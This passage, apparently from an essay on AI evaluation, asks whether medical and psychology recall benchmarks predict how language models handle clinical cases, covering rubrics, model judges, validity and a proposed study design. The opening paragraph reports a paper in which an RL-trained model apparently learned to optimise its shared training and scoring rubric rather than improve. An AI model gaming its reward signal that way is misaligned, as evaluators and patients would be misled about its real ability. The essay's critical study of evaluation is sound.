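Training on cases doesn't remove the problem if the same rubric is used for both the reward and the final score. *ResidencyRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning in simulated consultations to improve Gemini 3.5 Flash. The share of diagnoses rated at least 4 out of 5 rose from 81% to 88% on 200 new scenarios designed to test safety under pressure, and from 86.4% to 88.4% on 200 ordinary ones. The new scenarios came from the same generator as the training ones and were marked with the same automated rubric, so the paper treats the results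 mainly as evidence that the model learned to optimise its training signal. A developer who wants to know whether case ability improved needs a test that has different authors and markers and isn't used to choose between versions.

### When the case score is wrong

A large gap between recall and case scores can come from an overly demanding rubric rather than poor case analysis. In Zhao, Yang and colleagues' laboratory cases, models earned 37% of the points for applying evidence to the patient but only 17% for matching evidence, which required them to state the relevant rule and name a source. A model could lose those points and still give useful advice. This requirement doesn't explain all the low scores, since the models also earned only 16% of the points for recommendations.

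Scores also rose with answer length when Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked two of the models for concise, ordinary or detailed answers. A model that writes briefly by default may lose points for omitting things it would have included if asked for more detail.

The answer format or answer key may also make a score misleading. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies. In one set of tests, three models did very badly when they had to choose from fixed options, but recommended the emergency department when they answered in their own words. In another set, fixed options removed the errors.

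With the original prompts, six models underestimated urgency in 17% of emergency runs, but all of those errors came from a single asthma scenario. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, and a clinician who checked the answer key doubted that immediate emergency care was the only defensible answer. Reporting 17% as a general failure rate would therefore be misleading.

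Model judges add another source of error. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could detect medical answers that left out important information. In the valid comparisons, a judge had a 49% to 66% chance of rating a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, where guessing would give 50%. When the judge and clinician both labelled an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was missing warnings about complications such as pre-eclampsia.

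Judges seem to do better with specific criteria. Zhao, Yang and colleagues' automated grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Individual physicians agreed with a reference based on their colleagues' judgments 92.3% of the time. But all the answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none came from the larger set of cases with stated questions, so the grader might be less accurate on other answers. Yan and colleagues' rubric-based grader gave zero for critical errors, such as overlooking a reason not to use a drug, that a judge without a rubric missed.

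The case may also lack a detail a doctor would ask for. The laboratory reports came with little clinical background, so asking for the patient's history may be a sensible response even if the rubric gives no credit for it. Having qualified people answer the same cases would help show whether a low score reflects a weak model or an unfair question.

### Construct and criterion validity

Psychologists have long had to show that their tests are valid. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and criterion validity is how well its scores match or predict an outside result. Alaa and colleagues explain both with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire for which a psychiatrist's diagnosis is one possible criterion. Researchers can compare the diagnosis with scores from about the same time (concurrent validity) or see whether scores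 predict later episodes of depression (predictive validity).

A questionnaire could pass that test and still be a poor measure of depression, for instance if it asked mostly about sleep. It would then have poor content validity, which is how well the questions cover the whole subject. A 1982 review found that the inventory fully covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria then in use, partly covered two and left out agitation. Alaa and colleagues found a similar imbalance in MedQA, which has too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment compared with real clinical notes.

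To support construct validity, scores should also correlate with other measures of the same ability (convergent validity) and much less with measures of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). Kearns applies both ideas to language models. Discriminant validity is harder to show because of the general factor. If a psychology recall test correlates at 0.8 with both counselling cases and a programming test, it may be measuring little more than overall ability.

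In the modern view that Alaa and colleagues describe, researchers validate an interpretation or use of a score rather than the test itself. So a recall exam could be valid for rejecting weak models without being valid for approving strong ones.

Researchers rarely collect this evidence. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the papers presented some evidence of construct validity, but that evidence included arguments that the tasks were realistic. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

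*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks on 46 criteria. The most relevant one here is whether scores correlate with real clinical performance. Only one benchmark had any empirical evidence of this, and that evidence was preliminary. Another 28 discussed the link only in theory, and the rest didn't address it. The paper's percentages appear to be based on 53 benchmarks rather than 56, so the last group could be 24 or 27.

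The researchers scored the benchmarks from public documents and gave no credit for anything undocumented. A language model suggested scores, which three researchers then checked and corrected. The researchers may therefore have missed evidence for some benchmarks, though probably not enough to change the overall results.

Chen and colleagues also ran their own test, comparing three models' MedQA scores with their scores on 100 published cases from the *JAMA* Clinical Challenge. They found a correlation of 0.946. But with only three models, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur about a fifth of the time even if the true correlation were zero. Published cases also differ from clinical practice.

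### A study that would test the proxy

A good test of the proxy would start with matched topics. Suppose researchers chose 200 topics in psychology and wrote four questions on each. For intrusive thoughts, the questions might look like this:

| | Four options | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Choose the definition of an intrusive thought | Define an intrusive thought |
| Case | Choose the main problem of the man on the footbridge | Explain his main problem and what to ask next |

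Comparing the rows shows the effect of moving from recall to cases, and comparing the columns shows the effect of format. Zhao, Yang and colleagues couldn't separate these effects because all their recall questions were multiple choice and all their cases were open-ended. With matched topics, researchers can also check whether a model that recalls a fact correctly is more likely to solve the case that requires it.

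The questions should be written after the models' release and kept private until testing ends. Specialists who don't work for the models' developers should write them and agree in advance on which answers are defensible. Some cases should come in several wordings, including versions that leave out a necessary detail, where a model earns credit for asking about it.

The study would need many unrelated models, ideally one per base model. With 40 models and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from 0.65 to 0.89. Of two models, the one with the higher recall score would then do better on cases between 73% and 85% of the time. Finding 40 unrelated models might be possible across a wide range of ability, but there are far fewer at the top, so the study would be less useful for choosing among the strongest.

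McKinney and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, running each case several times and comparing models on the same cases. Repeated runs reduce random variation in a model's answers, but not the chance error from which questions the researchers happened to write. With 200 topics and a score of 60%, that error is still about 3.5 points.

Experts should mark the written answers without knowing which model wrote them. If two experts marked both written answers on 50 of the topics, 40 models would require 8,000 marks. For comparison, *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) assembled 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies, which researchers can use to test model judges. A judge from a different model family could mark the remaining topics, provided it agreed with the experts on every model's answers, not just one model's.

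The researchers would then report a separate result for each meaning of "predicts", with an interval where possible.

| Claim | Result to report |
|---|---|
| Equal level | Average gap between recall and case scores in the same format |
| Same ranking | Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, for all models and for the strongest third |
| Adequacy | Share of models above the recall pass mark that meet the case standard, with severe errors counted separately |
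| Shared gains | Changes in both scores when the same model receives further training |

Evaluators should set the pass marks for both the factual exam and the case analysis before seeing any results. They should also check whether factual recall still predicts case scores after adjusting for performance on unrelated tests. If it doesn't, a general benchmark would serve just as well.

Such a study would still test only written cases. McKinney and colleagues describe later stages in which a model first runs silently alongside normal care and is then compared with it in a randomised trial. Raman and colleagues likewise propose testing each assumption in stages, and suggest giving every benchmark a card that states who wrote the questions, what information they include and who makes the final decision.

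### When a recall test is still useful

Recall tests are cheap, quick and easy to mark, so they are good for eliminating weak models. If recall and case scores correlate at 0.7, a model two standard deviations below average on recall has only about a 2.5% chance of being above average on cases. A buyer with 50 candidates could safely drop the worst and spend the money saved on testing the rest on cases. McKinney and colleagues call exam-style benchmarks an "early signal" of performance, though not enough to show clinical readiness.

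The second use is to find out why a model got a case wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing the knowledge a benchmark depends on. If a model fails the MedQA case about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a tester can ask directly which gene mutations cause the disease. A wrong answer points to missing knowledge, and the tester can supply the fact and try the case again. If the model answers correctly, it more likely failed the case because it didn't recognise the disease, and more textbook facts may not help.

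Recall tests can also catch accidental damage. A developer who updates a counselling model can check within minutes whether it still correctly answers questions about the warning signs of suicide. A lower score would be a good reason to delay the release, although an unchanged score wouldn't show that the model detects those signs in a client.
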